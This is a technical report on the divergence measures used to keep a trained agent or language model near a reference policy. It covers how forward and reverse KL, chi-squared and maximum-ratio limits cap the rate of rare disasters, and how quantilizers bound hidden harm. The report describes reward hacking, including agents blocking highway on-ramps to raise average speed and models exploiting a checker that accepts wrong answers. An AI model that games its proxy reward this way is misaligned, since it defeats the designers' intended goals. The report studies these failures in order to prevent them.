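# Distance measures for keeping an AI agent close to reference behavior

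## What has to be chosen when an agent is told to stay near reference behavior

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the results of an AI agent's actions, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The score rarely captures exactly what the designers want, and an agent that optimizes it hard enough can end up doing something strange or harmful. One common safeguard is to keep the agent near a reference, which is behavior that people know and more or less trust, such as that of a human demonstrator or of the same model before the current round of training. The designers measure how far the agent has moved from the reference, and they either subtract that distance from the score or limit it.

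Chatbot developers routinely keep a model near reference behavior. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from people's judgments, describes a penalty on the KL divergence from an earlier model as the most popular variant as of 2026. KL is one of several distance measures, and each can be applied to different things. The important question for safety is whether an agent that acts almost like the reference also leaves the world almost as the reference would. That depends heavily on which distance the designers choose and what they apply it to.

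Some vocabulary first. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. The reference policy is the one to stay near, and the learned policy is the one that training optimizes. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the full sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. State occupancy is the share of time a policy spends in each state; state-action occupancy also records which action the policy takes there. Papers often give later steps less weight through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which turns the definition into

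occupancy(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum, over steps t, of γ^t whenever the agent is in state s and takes action a.

A policy's expected reward is then its occupancy times the reward, summed over all state-action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy, meaning they visit the same states and take the same actions there equally often, therefore have the same expected reward, whatever the reward function.

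### Where a proxy reward deserves trust

Designers optimize a proxy reward, which only approximates the true goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a toy example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. They call a proxy hackable if it prefers one policy to another while the true reward prefers the reverse. This condition is easy to meet, because over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

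A definition that rules out nearly every proxy isn't much help to someone who has to use one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies, which is by picturing ordinary behavior and choosing a number that tracks the goal under that behavior. It defines a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy that does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The reference policy therefore determines both where the proxy is meaningful and the score below which the optimization has failed.

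The correlation breaks down in their traffic simulator, where a few autonomous cars share the road with many human drivers and the true goal is short commutes. Average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. But a policy that optimizes average speed learns to block the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic flows freely, cars on the ramps never reach their destinations, and the true reward falls from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands). Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary driving would not have exposed the flaw. The true reward also fell below the reference's in the other four environments, including a simulator of insulin dosing and a language model trained on a learned reward.

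Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same definition to look for the most damaging true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The damage has no limit for state-action pairs that the reference never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there. This is the basic argument for staying near the reference, and it applies to the states an agent reaches as much as to the actions it takes.

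*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls keeping an agent near reference behavior a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic policies, but accepts that it also gives up the best ones. A mediocre reference makes this worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty for departing from such a reference caps performance, while a weak one lets the policy exploit the proxy reward again.

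A distance restricts only how far the policy moves, so whether it moves in a good direction depends on the reward. The restriction can also prevent improvement. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), an automatic checker supplied the reward and sometimes accepted wrong answers. Training without a penalty made these accepted wrong answers rarer than in the original model. A strong enough KL penalty cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it tied the model to the original mix of right and wrong answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no method relying only on the checker and the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, and they count this kind of regularization among such methods.

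### A penalty or a limit

The rule comes in two forms. The penalty form subtracts the distance from the reward:

maximize (expected proxy reward) − β × distance(learned, reference)

Here β is a fixed weight, and a larger β keeps the policy closer. The limit form leaves the reward alone and rules out everything beyond a budget:

maximize (expected proxy reward), subject to distance(learned, reference) ≤ budget

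In this report's later formulas, the KL budget is the maximum total KL allowed over an episode, measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm.

In theory, penalizing distance and limiting it are nearly interchangeable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) contains a proof for KL. Suppose a policy maximizes the penalized objective. If another policy had a higher reward at no greater distance from the reference, it would also score higher on the penalized objective, which is a contradiction. The penalized optimum is therefore also the best policy within its own distance. Conversely, for every optimum under a limit, some penalty weight makes the same policy optimal. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) has a related lemma for the extreme cases. If the unrestricted optimum is already within the limit, the matching penalty weight is zero. If the limit is zero, so that the policy must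 match its target exactly, no finite penalty weight is enough in general.

The equivalence is hard to use in practice because nobody knows before training which β corresponds to which budget. The two forms also respond differently to mistakes in the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so under a penalty, a large enough error in the proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for a very large departure from the reference. Under a limit, doubling every reward does not change the optimum. A weakness of the limit is that the optimum uses the whole budget whenever the budget binds, even if the last bit of distance adds almost no reward. Under a penalty, the optimum includes extra distance only if the added reward is at least as large as the added penalty.

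Practical training also affects the choice between a penalty and a limit. The theory behind *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a standard training algorithm, supports a penalty, but the weight it recommends would make each update tiny, so the algorithm uses a limit. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) adds that a single penalty weight, β, rarely suits different problems, or even one problem from start to finish. *DisCO* (2025) combines the two approaches by penalizing the square of any amount over the budget. This penalty has no effect while the policy stays within the budget, whereas an ordinary KL penalty always pulls the policy toward the reference.

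These three algorithms measure distance from the policy just before the latest update, which doesn't guarantee that the agent stays near a fixed, trusted reference, because many small permitted changes can add up to a large one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) quantifies this for training that periodically replaces the reference with the current policy: at the optimum, k rounds with penalty weight β should give the same policy as a single round with weight β/k. In its experiments, the proxy reward roughly matched this prediction. The true reward was significantly higher with the replacements than without, which the formula doesn't predict and the paper attributes to the path that training takes. A designer who wants a guarantee about total drift still has to measure from a fixed reference.

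### What the word "distance" leaves open

Once the form and the reference are fixed, the designer still has to choose what to compare. The measure could compare the probabilities of single actions in a given state, the probabilities of whole trajectories, or occupancy, meaning where the agent spends its time. For a language model, the designer also has to decide whether an action is one token (a word or piece of a word) or an entire response.

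The designer must then choose a formula for measuring the distance between the two policies. In the list below, "learned" and "reference" stand for the probabilities that these policies assign to whatever the designer has decided to compare.

- Total variation, TV(learned, reference): the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event.
- Reverse KL, KL(learned || reference): the average of log(learned/reference) over what the learned policy does.
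- Forward KL, KL(reference || learned): the average of log(reference/learned) over what the reference does.
- Chi-squared divergence, χ²(learned || reference): the average of learned/reference over what the learned policy does, minus one.
- Maximum ratio, max(learned/reference): the largest value of that ratio over all outcomes. Its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of infinite order.
- Wasserstein distance, W(learned, reference): the least average cost of moving probability so that one distribution becomes the other, given a ground cost, which is a chosen distance between individual actions or states.

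The first four measures belong to one family. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, write it as the average of f(learned probability/reference probability) over the reference's behavior, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(x) = x log x gives reverse KL, f(x) = −log x gives forward KL, (x − 1)² gives chi-squared, and ½|x − 1| gives total variation. These four and the maximum ratio depend only on the probabilities. If a flood is as likely as a harmless click of a switch under each policy, the two contribute the same amount. Only the Wasserstein distance uses information about which outcomes resemble each other, and the designer has to supply that information.

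The KL divergences and chi-squared also depend on the order of the two policies, which is one reason Lambert calls "KL distance" a colloquialism. Published algorithms use different orders. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* limits KL(old || new), while *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a later method for agents under safety constraints, limits KL(new || old).

Finally, a distance between actions gives one number per state, and these numbers have to be combined. The theory of *Trust Region Policy Optimization* takes the maximum over all states, while the practical algorithm takes an average, and the two performed similarly in its experiments. Taking an average also requires choosing which policy's states to average over. *Constrained Policy Optimization* uses the states that the old policy visits. The usual language-model penalty, as Laidlaw and colleagues write it, uses the states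 that the learned policy visits. This choice matters for safety because an average over the reference's states gives no weight to states that only the learned policy reaches. Cohen and colleagues avoid averaging over states. They compare the probabilities of the whole remaining sequence of actions and take the worst case over what the agent might observe along the way.

### An operator and a valve

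The following example illustrates these choices, and later sections return to it. An operator agent runs a site with one valve. An episode has 100 steps, and at each step the agent either waits or opens the valve. Opening it floods the site for the rest of the episode, whatever the agent does next. At every step, the reference opens the valve with probability 0.0001 and the learned policy opens it with probability 0.01, whether or not the site has already flooded. A proxy reward that gives a little credit for flow through the pipe and omits flood damage could produce such a learned policy.

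Total variation can be used to compare the two policies one action at a time. Their probabilities of opening differ by 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099, and their probabilities of waiting differ by the same amount, so the total variation at each step is 0.0099, which is small on a scale from 0 to 1. Both policies wait at least 99 percent of the time, so someone who watched a single step could hardly tell them apart. A designer who allowed a total variation of 0.01 per step would approve the learned policy.

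The site is dry at the end of the episode only if the agent waits at all 100 steps. The reference does this with probability 0.9999^100, or about 0.990, which leaves a 1.0 percent chance of a flood. The learned policy does it with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.366, which leaves a 63.4 percent chance. The gap between the policies never exceeds one percentage point at any step, but the agent has 100 chances to open the valve and no way to undo it.

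## Forward and reverse KL

Reverse KL averages over the learned policy's behavior, so it mainly penalizes behavior that the agent has added. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's behavior instead, so it mainly penalizes behavior that the agent has dropped.

### What each direction punishes

Suppose the reference picks actions A and B with probability 0.5 each. A learned policy that always picks A has a reverse KL of log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69 nats. Its forward KL is infinite because it assigns zero probability to B, which the reference picks half the time.

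Now suppose the learned policy picks A and B with probability 0.495 each and picks C, an action the reference never takes, with probability 0.01. Its reverse KL is infinite. Its forward KL is only log(0.5/0.495) ≈ 0.01. This value reflects only the small drop in the probabilities of A and B, so it would be the same whether C were harmless or catastrophic.

The operator from the valve example falls between these extremes because its reference occasionally opens the valve. At a single step, the learned policy has a reverse KL of about 0.036 nats and a forward KL of about 0.009 nats. If the reference never opened the valve, the reverse KL would be infinite, but the forward KL would rise only to 0.010 nats.

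An unlimited penalty can also destabilize training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied agents that stay near a policy fitted to demonstrations. In the experiment, the fitted policy's average action stayed at a level that earned 60 percent of optimal performance, and only the spread around it shrank. As the spread approached zero, the fitted policy gave almost no probability to nearly every other action, so the KL terms and the training gradients exploded, training became unstable and returns got worse.

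Papers also disagree about which direction to call forward and which to call reverse, so it is safer to read the formula than the name. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calls its penalties forward KL, but its formula is KL(learned || reference), which most of the literature calls reverse KL.

### The best policy under each penalty

Let R(a) be the proxy reward for action a. With a reverse-KL penalty, the objective is the average, over the learned policy's actions, of

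R(a) − β log(learned(a)/reference(a)).

To find the optimum, define a target policy:

target(a) = reference(a) × exp(R(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference(a) × exp(R(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for R(a) and substituting it into the objective gives an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses:

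objective = β log Z − β KL(learned || target)

Z does not depend on the learned policy, and the KL term is zero only when the learned policy equals the target, so the target is the optimal policy. It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

With a forward-KL penalty, the part of the objective that depends on the learned policy is

the sum over a of [learned(a) × R(a) + β × reference(a) × log learned(a)].

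At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise this sum. Extra probability on action a adds R(a) + β × reference(a)/learned(a) per unit, so this quantity must equal the same number λ for every action that the reference takes. Rearranging gives

learned(a) = β × reference(a) / (λ − R(a)).

If the reference sometimes takes a highest-reward action, λ is the value above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive both optima in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and point out that they belong to quite different families.

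The difference matters a great deal for a rare hack. Suppose the reference takes a reward-hacking action with probability 0.000001. The hack has a proxy reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. The two formulas then give the hack these probabilities:

| Penalty weight β | Optimum under reverse KL | Optimum under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00016% | 0.0002% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 80% |
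| 0.1 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 95% |

At β = 0.1, reverse KL multiplies the hack's weight by exp(10), or about 22,000, which still leaves its probability at about 2 percent. Forward KL raises the probability to about 90 percent. A policy that hacks 90 percent of the time has a forward KL of only 2.3 nats, because forward KL averages over the reference's behavior and the policy has only cut the probability of ordinary behavior to a tenth. The penalty is 0.23, against a reward of 0.9. The same policy has a reverse KL of 12.1 nats, so the penalty is 1.21, which exceeds the reward.

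Reverse KL also stops suppressing the hack if β is too small, and the change is abrupt. Halving β to 0.05 squares the multiplier, to about 485 million, and the hack gets almost all the probability. The tipping point, where the hack and everything else are equally likely, is β = 1/log(1,000,000), or about 0.072. A rarer hack would have a lower tipping point. Under forward KL, the rarity of the hack offers almost no protection once β is below the reward gap of 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that the total probability of everything except the highest-reward option is at most β × (1 − that option's reference probability), divided by the reward gap to the next-best option. At β = 0.1, the bound is 0.1, which matches the 90 percent in the table.

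If the reference never takes the hack, reverse KL keeps the hack's probability at zero for every positive β. Forward KL still gives the hack a probability of 90 percent at β = 0.1, because the optimum can move probability to actions the reference never takes when they earn more than any action it does take, as GX-Chen and colleagues show.

These are the optima that perfect training would reach. Real training can reinforce the hack only after sampling it, and 100,000 attempts by the reference policy would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Missing it would be a matter of luck, however, and a longer run would be more likely to include it. The next section covers what each formula can guarantee about rare disasters.

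### Samples, and why behavior cloning is forward KL

The two directions also need different data. Estimating reverse KL requires actions sampled from the learned policy and the reference's probability for each one. Both are easy to get when the reference is an earlier model. But when the reference is a person, nobody knows how likely that person was to take an action that only the agent has tried.

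Training with forward KL requires actions sampled from the reference and the probabilities that the learned policy assigns to those actions. The reference's own probabilities contribute only a constant, which training can ignore, so a log of what a person did is enough reference data.

Behavior cloning uses such a log to train a policy to give high probability to each recorded action in the state where the demonstrator took it. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that this minimizes the forward KL between the demonstrator's and learner's distributions over whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for demonstrator and learner, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving the usual behavior-cloning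 loss. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, likewise describes supervised fine-tuning of language models (training on example responses) as minimizing a forward KL toward the examples.

Reverse KL between trajectories also reduces to a comparison of actions, but in the states that the learner visits. Making that comparison directly requires asking the demonstrator what they would do in those states. For cases where the demonstrator can't be asked, Ke and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to distinguish the learner's samples from the demonstrator's. They concede that an accurate estimate of reverse KL may require exponentially many samples.

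They accept this difficulty because forward KL can fail badly when demonstrations have several modes, or separate clusters of common behavior. For example, a driver might pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A learner restricted to a single bell curve of steering angles can't represent both. Forward KL severely penalizes leaving out either side, so the best bell curve is centered between them and the car hits the tree. Reverse KL penalizes steering where the driver never steers, so the best bell curve covers only one side.

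Ke and colleagues tested this in a problem with three actions, where the expert takes a and b equally often and never takes c. The learner could always take a, always take b, or follow a mixture that takes a and b with a small probability ε each and c the rest of the time. They computed every divergence exactly to rule out estimation error. Minimizing reverse KL selected a policy that always takes one of the expert's actions, except when ε was large, while minimizing forward KL selected the mixture. With ε = 0.1, the mixture takes c 80 percent of the time, but its forward KL is only 1.6 nats, while that of "always a" is infinite. In a three-by-three grid with an undesirable center, minimizing reverse KL similarly selected one of the expert's routes, and minimizing forward KL selected a path between them.

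Their results on simulated robots are weaker evidence about the effect of KL direction. The reverse-KL method matched the baseline on three tasks and got more reward on three others, but the baseline minimized the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and related to KL. The demonstrations also had only one mode, and both methods needed some of the true reward mixed in to train reliably.

### Does forward KL preserve variety?

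Results like these are behind the common rule of thumb that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and forward KL is "mass-covering". In the driving example, the learner had to compromise because it could not represent the demonstrator's behavior. A learner that could steer left half the time and right half the time would have zero divergence in both directions. The rule of thumb therefore does not establish that a forward-KL penalty will keep a language model's answers varied, though many researchers infer this from it.

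A language model assigns a separate probability to every possible next token, so it is much closer to this flexible learner. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the right thing to examine is then the target that the objective specifies. For a reverse-KL penalty, the ratio between any two answers at the optimum follows from the formula above:

log(target(1)/target(2)) = log(reference(1)/reference(2)) + (R(1) − R(2))/β

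Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, the better answer becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other, so a perfectly trained model would give practically only one answer.

If the two rewards are equal, the second term is zero, and the ratio is the same as under the reference. This holds for both directions of KL and every β. For example, a correct solution that is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference stays a thousand times less likely. When the less likely answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer becomes more likely. In one of the paper's simulations, two modes had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The formula predicts that the more likely mode changes at β = 0.25/1.9, or about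 0.132, and in training it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026, ICLR version) concludes that under common settings, both forward and reverse KL tend to specify a target concentrated on a single high-reward region. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar view, attributing the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which KL only counteracts.

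The old rule is still partly true. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the forward-KL optimum keeps at least β/(1 + β) of each action's reference probability, which is 9 percent at β = 0.1 and 0.1 percent at β = 0.001. Under reverse KL, the corresponding minimum is exp(−1/β), which is 0.005 percent at β = 0.1 and less than 10^−400 percent at β = 0.001. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the reverse-KL optimum gives every action some probability and concludes that KL prevents mode collapse, but these minimums are too small for that conclusion to matter much in practice.

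GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter language model to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-penalized runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model favored. The target doesn't fully explain this, and the training process must also cause some of the collapse, because the target preserves the original ratio between 1 and 2 and so could not turn a preference for 1 into always answering 2.

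Their remedy raises the reward of good answers that are unlikely under the reference, just enough to make all answers above a quality threshold equally probable. They tested it on open-ended chat with both directions of KL. A separate reward model scored the results at 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, against 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard algorithms. Out of ten answers, 4.14 were distinct with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, against 3.96 and 3.88 for the standard algorithms. The gaps between the two directions are small relative to the reported uncertainty, so this experiment doesn't show which is better.

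The remedy raises a safety concern because it removes the reference's influence over how likely a high-scoring answer should be, even when that answer is a hack that scores above the threshold. Without the remedy, the penalty never promotes a rare answer over an equally rewarded common one. That is a defect for someone who wants new proofs, but it may be the reason to use a penalty for someone who wants to stay near trusted behavior.

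### Experiments that compare the directions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence for forward KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained models on problems with automatic checkers and measured accuracy on a single attempt and Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. A model that has lost variety tends to do well on single-attempt accuracy and poorly on Pass@k. The first four rows below are for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries on the Bird benchmark. Spider is a different query benchmark, and the fourth row tests the same model on mathematics. The last row is for a Qwen model trained on mathematics. They ran GRPO, a standard algorithm for training reasoning models, without a KL penalty.

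| Test (percent solved) | Original model | GRPO, no KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, one attempt | 42.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Bird, 16 attempts | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Spider, 16 attempts | 93.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics after query training, 8 to 64 attempts | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen on mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts | 65.4 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

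The two directions perform almost equally well on Bird itself. Forward KL does better on tasks that the training didn't cover, where the reverse-KL model lost more mathematical ability than the model with no penalty.

However, the comparison changes more than the direction of the KL. Li and colleagues applied forward KL only to correct answers on problems that the original model had solved in at least six of eight attempts for Llama, or seven of eight for Qwen. On all other problems, the model trained on reward alone. The forward-KL term therefore works like rehearsal of old correct answers and places no restriction on the hard problems, where the incentive to find a trick is strongest. In a variant that used the Jensen-Shannon divergence and applied both the divergence term and the reward to the whole dataset, Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6 percent, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4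 percent, below plain GRPO.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes lost variety to reverse KL and proposes an approximation to forward KL. It measures forward KL against a target built from groups of sampled answers, so its objective differs from a penalty for leaving a fixed reference. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL clearly outperformed reverse KL, but its comparison policy was a modified copy of the current policy. The paper's explanation is that forward KL only stops the model from discarding plausible tokens and leaves it free to explore beyond them. That freedom helps with hard mathematics, but it also let the hack through in the worked case.

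*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It suggests that forward KL kept the model's choices too random. The method of estimating KL from samples also affected the results, especially for forward KL, so some published differences between the two directions may be partly due to differences between estimators.

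Lambert adds a case in which the rule of thumb wrongly suggests that fine-tuning on examples, which minimizes forward KL, should preserve old skills better than reinforcement learning. "Mass-covering" refers to covering whichever distribution comes first in the formula, which here is the new data rather than the trusted reference. In his illustration, stretching the model over the new data pulls probability away from its old skills, while reverse KL can shift one mode toward the new task and leave the old one alone.

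### Current practice

Developers still usually use reverse KL to penalize distance from an earlier model, but the training code can differ from the formula in the paper. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) describes an example in GRPO, which uses an estimator called K3. For each token sampled from the learned policy, K3 is w − 1 − log w, where w is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the learned policy. The average of w is 1, so the average of K3 is the reverse KL. But the updates differentiate K3 for the sampled tokens without accounting for how changing the policy changes which tokens are sampled, so they follow the gradient of forward KL.

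K3 resists a rare hack much less than true reverse KL does. Under K3, the push against a sampled token is proportional to 1 − w, where w is the token's reference probability divided by its learned probability, so this factor never exceeds 1. Under true reverse KL, the push is proportional to log(learned/reference). When a hack with reference probability 0.000001 reaches a learned probability of 2 percent, the two factors are about 1 and 9.9. A developer's chart can therefore show reverse KL while the updates apply the much weaker resistance of forward KL. Zhang and Ba give corrected estimators that have the right average and gradient.

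Other developers keep reverse KL and change the reference. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the reference with a guide function and reports gains in both single-attempt accuracy and Pass@k. Zhang and Ba let the reference follow the model as a moving average. He and colleagues penalize distance from both the initial model and the current one. This raised the win rate against the initial model from 80.9 to 88.4 percent on a helpfulness test judged by another language model. If such training converges, the distance from the current model goes to zero, leaving only an ordinary penalty toward the initial model with a smaller weight, so some of the added freedom comes from that weaker penalty.

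Some runs have no KL penalty, particularly when an automatic checker supplies the reward. He and colleagues treat the penalty as a design choice that depends on the task, but an RLHF Book lecture cautions that the equivalence between reinforcement learning and reverse KL fails without it. The optimum then puts all probability on the highest-reward behavior, including any wrong answers that the checker mistakenly scores as highly as correct ones. The reference still matters because training starts from it, and the same lecture says that learning from the model's own samples favors solutions with a small KL. This tendency may keep a short run close to the reference, but it doesn't limit how far a longer run can move away.

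## How strongly each formula limits rare, bad outcomes

If the reference policy causes some disaster with probability q, a limit on distance also caps p, the probability that the learned policy causes it. We can find the cap by sorting all outcomes into two groups, "disaster" and "no disaster", and comparing only the probabilities of the groups. Grouping outcomes never increases any of the distances below, so a policy that is within the limit stays within it after grouping. A policy can reach the cap by multiplying the probability of every disastrous outcome by one factor and the probability of every other outcome by another.

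### Deriving the caps

Let p be the probability of a disaster under the agent's behavior and q its probability under the reference behavior. Total variation is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any event, so limiting it to d gives p ≤ q + d. Limiting the ratio of the agent's probability to the reference probability to M for every outcome gives p ≤ Mq.

With two groups, chi-squared equals (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Requiring this to be at most X gives

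p ≤ q + √(X × q(1 − q)).

For a reverse-KL limit of K, the condition is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

The terms p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) add up to at least −log 2, and −(1 − p) log(1 − q) is never negative. Dropping the latter leaves p log(1/q) − log 2 ≤ K, so

p ≤ (K + log 2)/log(1/q).

When q is tiny, forward KL is close to −log(1 − p). A limit of F therefore allows p to reach about 1 − exp(−F), which does not depend on q.

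| Limit | Cap on p | If q = 0.000001 | If q = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.01 | q + d | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL of 1 nat | about 1 − exp(−F) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reverse KL of 1 nat | (K + log 2)/log(1/q) | 0.095 | 0.043 |
| Chi-squared of 1 | q + √(Xq(1 − q)) | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Maximum ratio of e ≈ 2.72 | Mq | 0.0000027 | 2.7 × 10^−12 |

The reverse-KL entries solve the exact condition. The simpler formula is a little looser and gives 0.12 and 0.06.

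The last column shows how much each measure's cap on the agent's probability of a disaster depends on how rare the disaster is under the reference. If the disaster is a million times rarer, the maximum-ratio cap falls by a factor of a million, the chi-squared cap by a factor of a thousand, and the reverse-KL cap by only about half. The other two caps don't change.

### A budget of 1 means different things

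The table's limits aren't equally strict, so a fairer comparison sets each budget just high enough to allow the same harmless change. Suppose the reference picks ordinary actions A and B about equally often, and the designer wants to let the agent pick A every time.

| Measure | Budget needed to always pick A | Highest probability that this budget allows for a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|
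| Total variation | 0.5 | 50% |
| Forward KL | infinite | no cap |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 nats | 6.8% |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.1% |
| Maximum ratio | 2 | 0.0002% |

The last three are in the same order as before. Making reverse KL as strict about the disaster as chi-squared would require a budget of about 0.006 nats, which is too small to let the agent choose firmly between A and B.

There is no fixed rate for converting a budget in one distance into a budget in another. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives formulas for several distances under best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. For n = 10, the distances are at most 1.4 nats for reverse KL, 6.7 nats for forward KL, 4.3 for chi-squared and 0.70 for total variation. Forward KL is much larger than reverse KL because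 best-of-10 almost never returns the reference's worst answers. The maximum ratio is at most 10, since ten draws make any answer at most ten times as likely to appear. A one-in-a-million disaster therefore stays below one in 100,000, whereas a limit of 1.4 nats on reverse KL alone would allow a far higher probability. The caps describe the worst policy within a budget, so a particular policy can be much safer.

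Papers also scale chi-squared differently. Some put a factor of ½ in front, which halves the number for the same policy.

### Quantilizers and expected cost

Disasters differ in severity, so a designer may care more about expected harm than the probability of one event. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers to limit expected harm. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

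A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction and samples from it in the reference's proportions. If it keeps the top 1/M, each kept action becomes M times as likely as under the reference and every other action gets probability zero, though the action at the cutoff may get a factor in between. This is also the best policy for the proxy reward under a maximum-ratio limit of M, because raising the highest-scoring actions to that limit until the probabilities sum to one gives the highest expected reward.

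The cost bound takes one line. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer = sum over a of learned(a) × cost(a) ≤ M × expected cost under the reference.

Keeping only the top 1 percent of a human operator's behavior therefore leads to at most 100 times the operator's average hidden damage, even if no one knows what that damage is. The disaster cap Mq is the special case in which the disaster counts as 1 unit of damage and everything else counts as 0.

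The quantilizer guarantee only requires the average hidden cost under the reference to be finite, so an action with a very high cost is acceptable if the reference takes it rarely enough. The cost needs no upper limit, although a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from language models, says the guarantee disappears without one. In practice, a log of a few thousand human actions provides little information about the average cost of something that happens once in a million.

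The guarantee weakens or fails when the proxy omits benefits as well as harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true reward into the proxy and a hidden remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages at least −k over the demonstrations. If the remainder is never positive, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus Mk, and no other policy has a better guarantee. If the remainder can be as high as c, the guarantee drops by a further (M − 1)c. If the remainder has no upper limit, a few very large hidden benefits can offset frequent hidden harms in the demonstrations, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and discard the benefits, so only exact imitation has any guarantee.

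Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks by training networks to copy the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. In one task, a simulated hopping robot had to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded forward lean, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks. On the hopping task, the top-1-percent quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation, but the more lenient versions did not. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These tests support quantilizing over maximizing a bad proxy, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

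### The family from KL to the maximum ratio

KL and the maximum ratio are two members of one family, the Rényi divergences. The member of order α is

D_α(learned || reference) = (1/(α − 1)) × log of the average of (learned/reference)^(α − 1),

where the average is over what the learned policy does. As α approaches 1, this becomes reverse KL. At α = 2 it is log(1 + chi-squared), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the maximum ratio. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios.

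For any order above 1, a limit of D on this divergence caps the disaster at

p ≤ (exp(D) × q)^((α − 1)/α).

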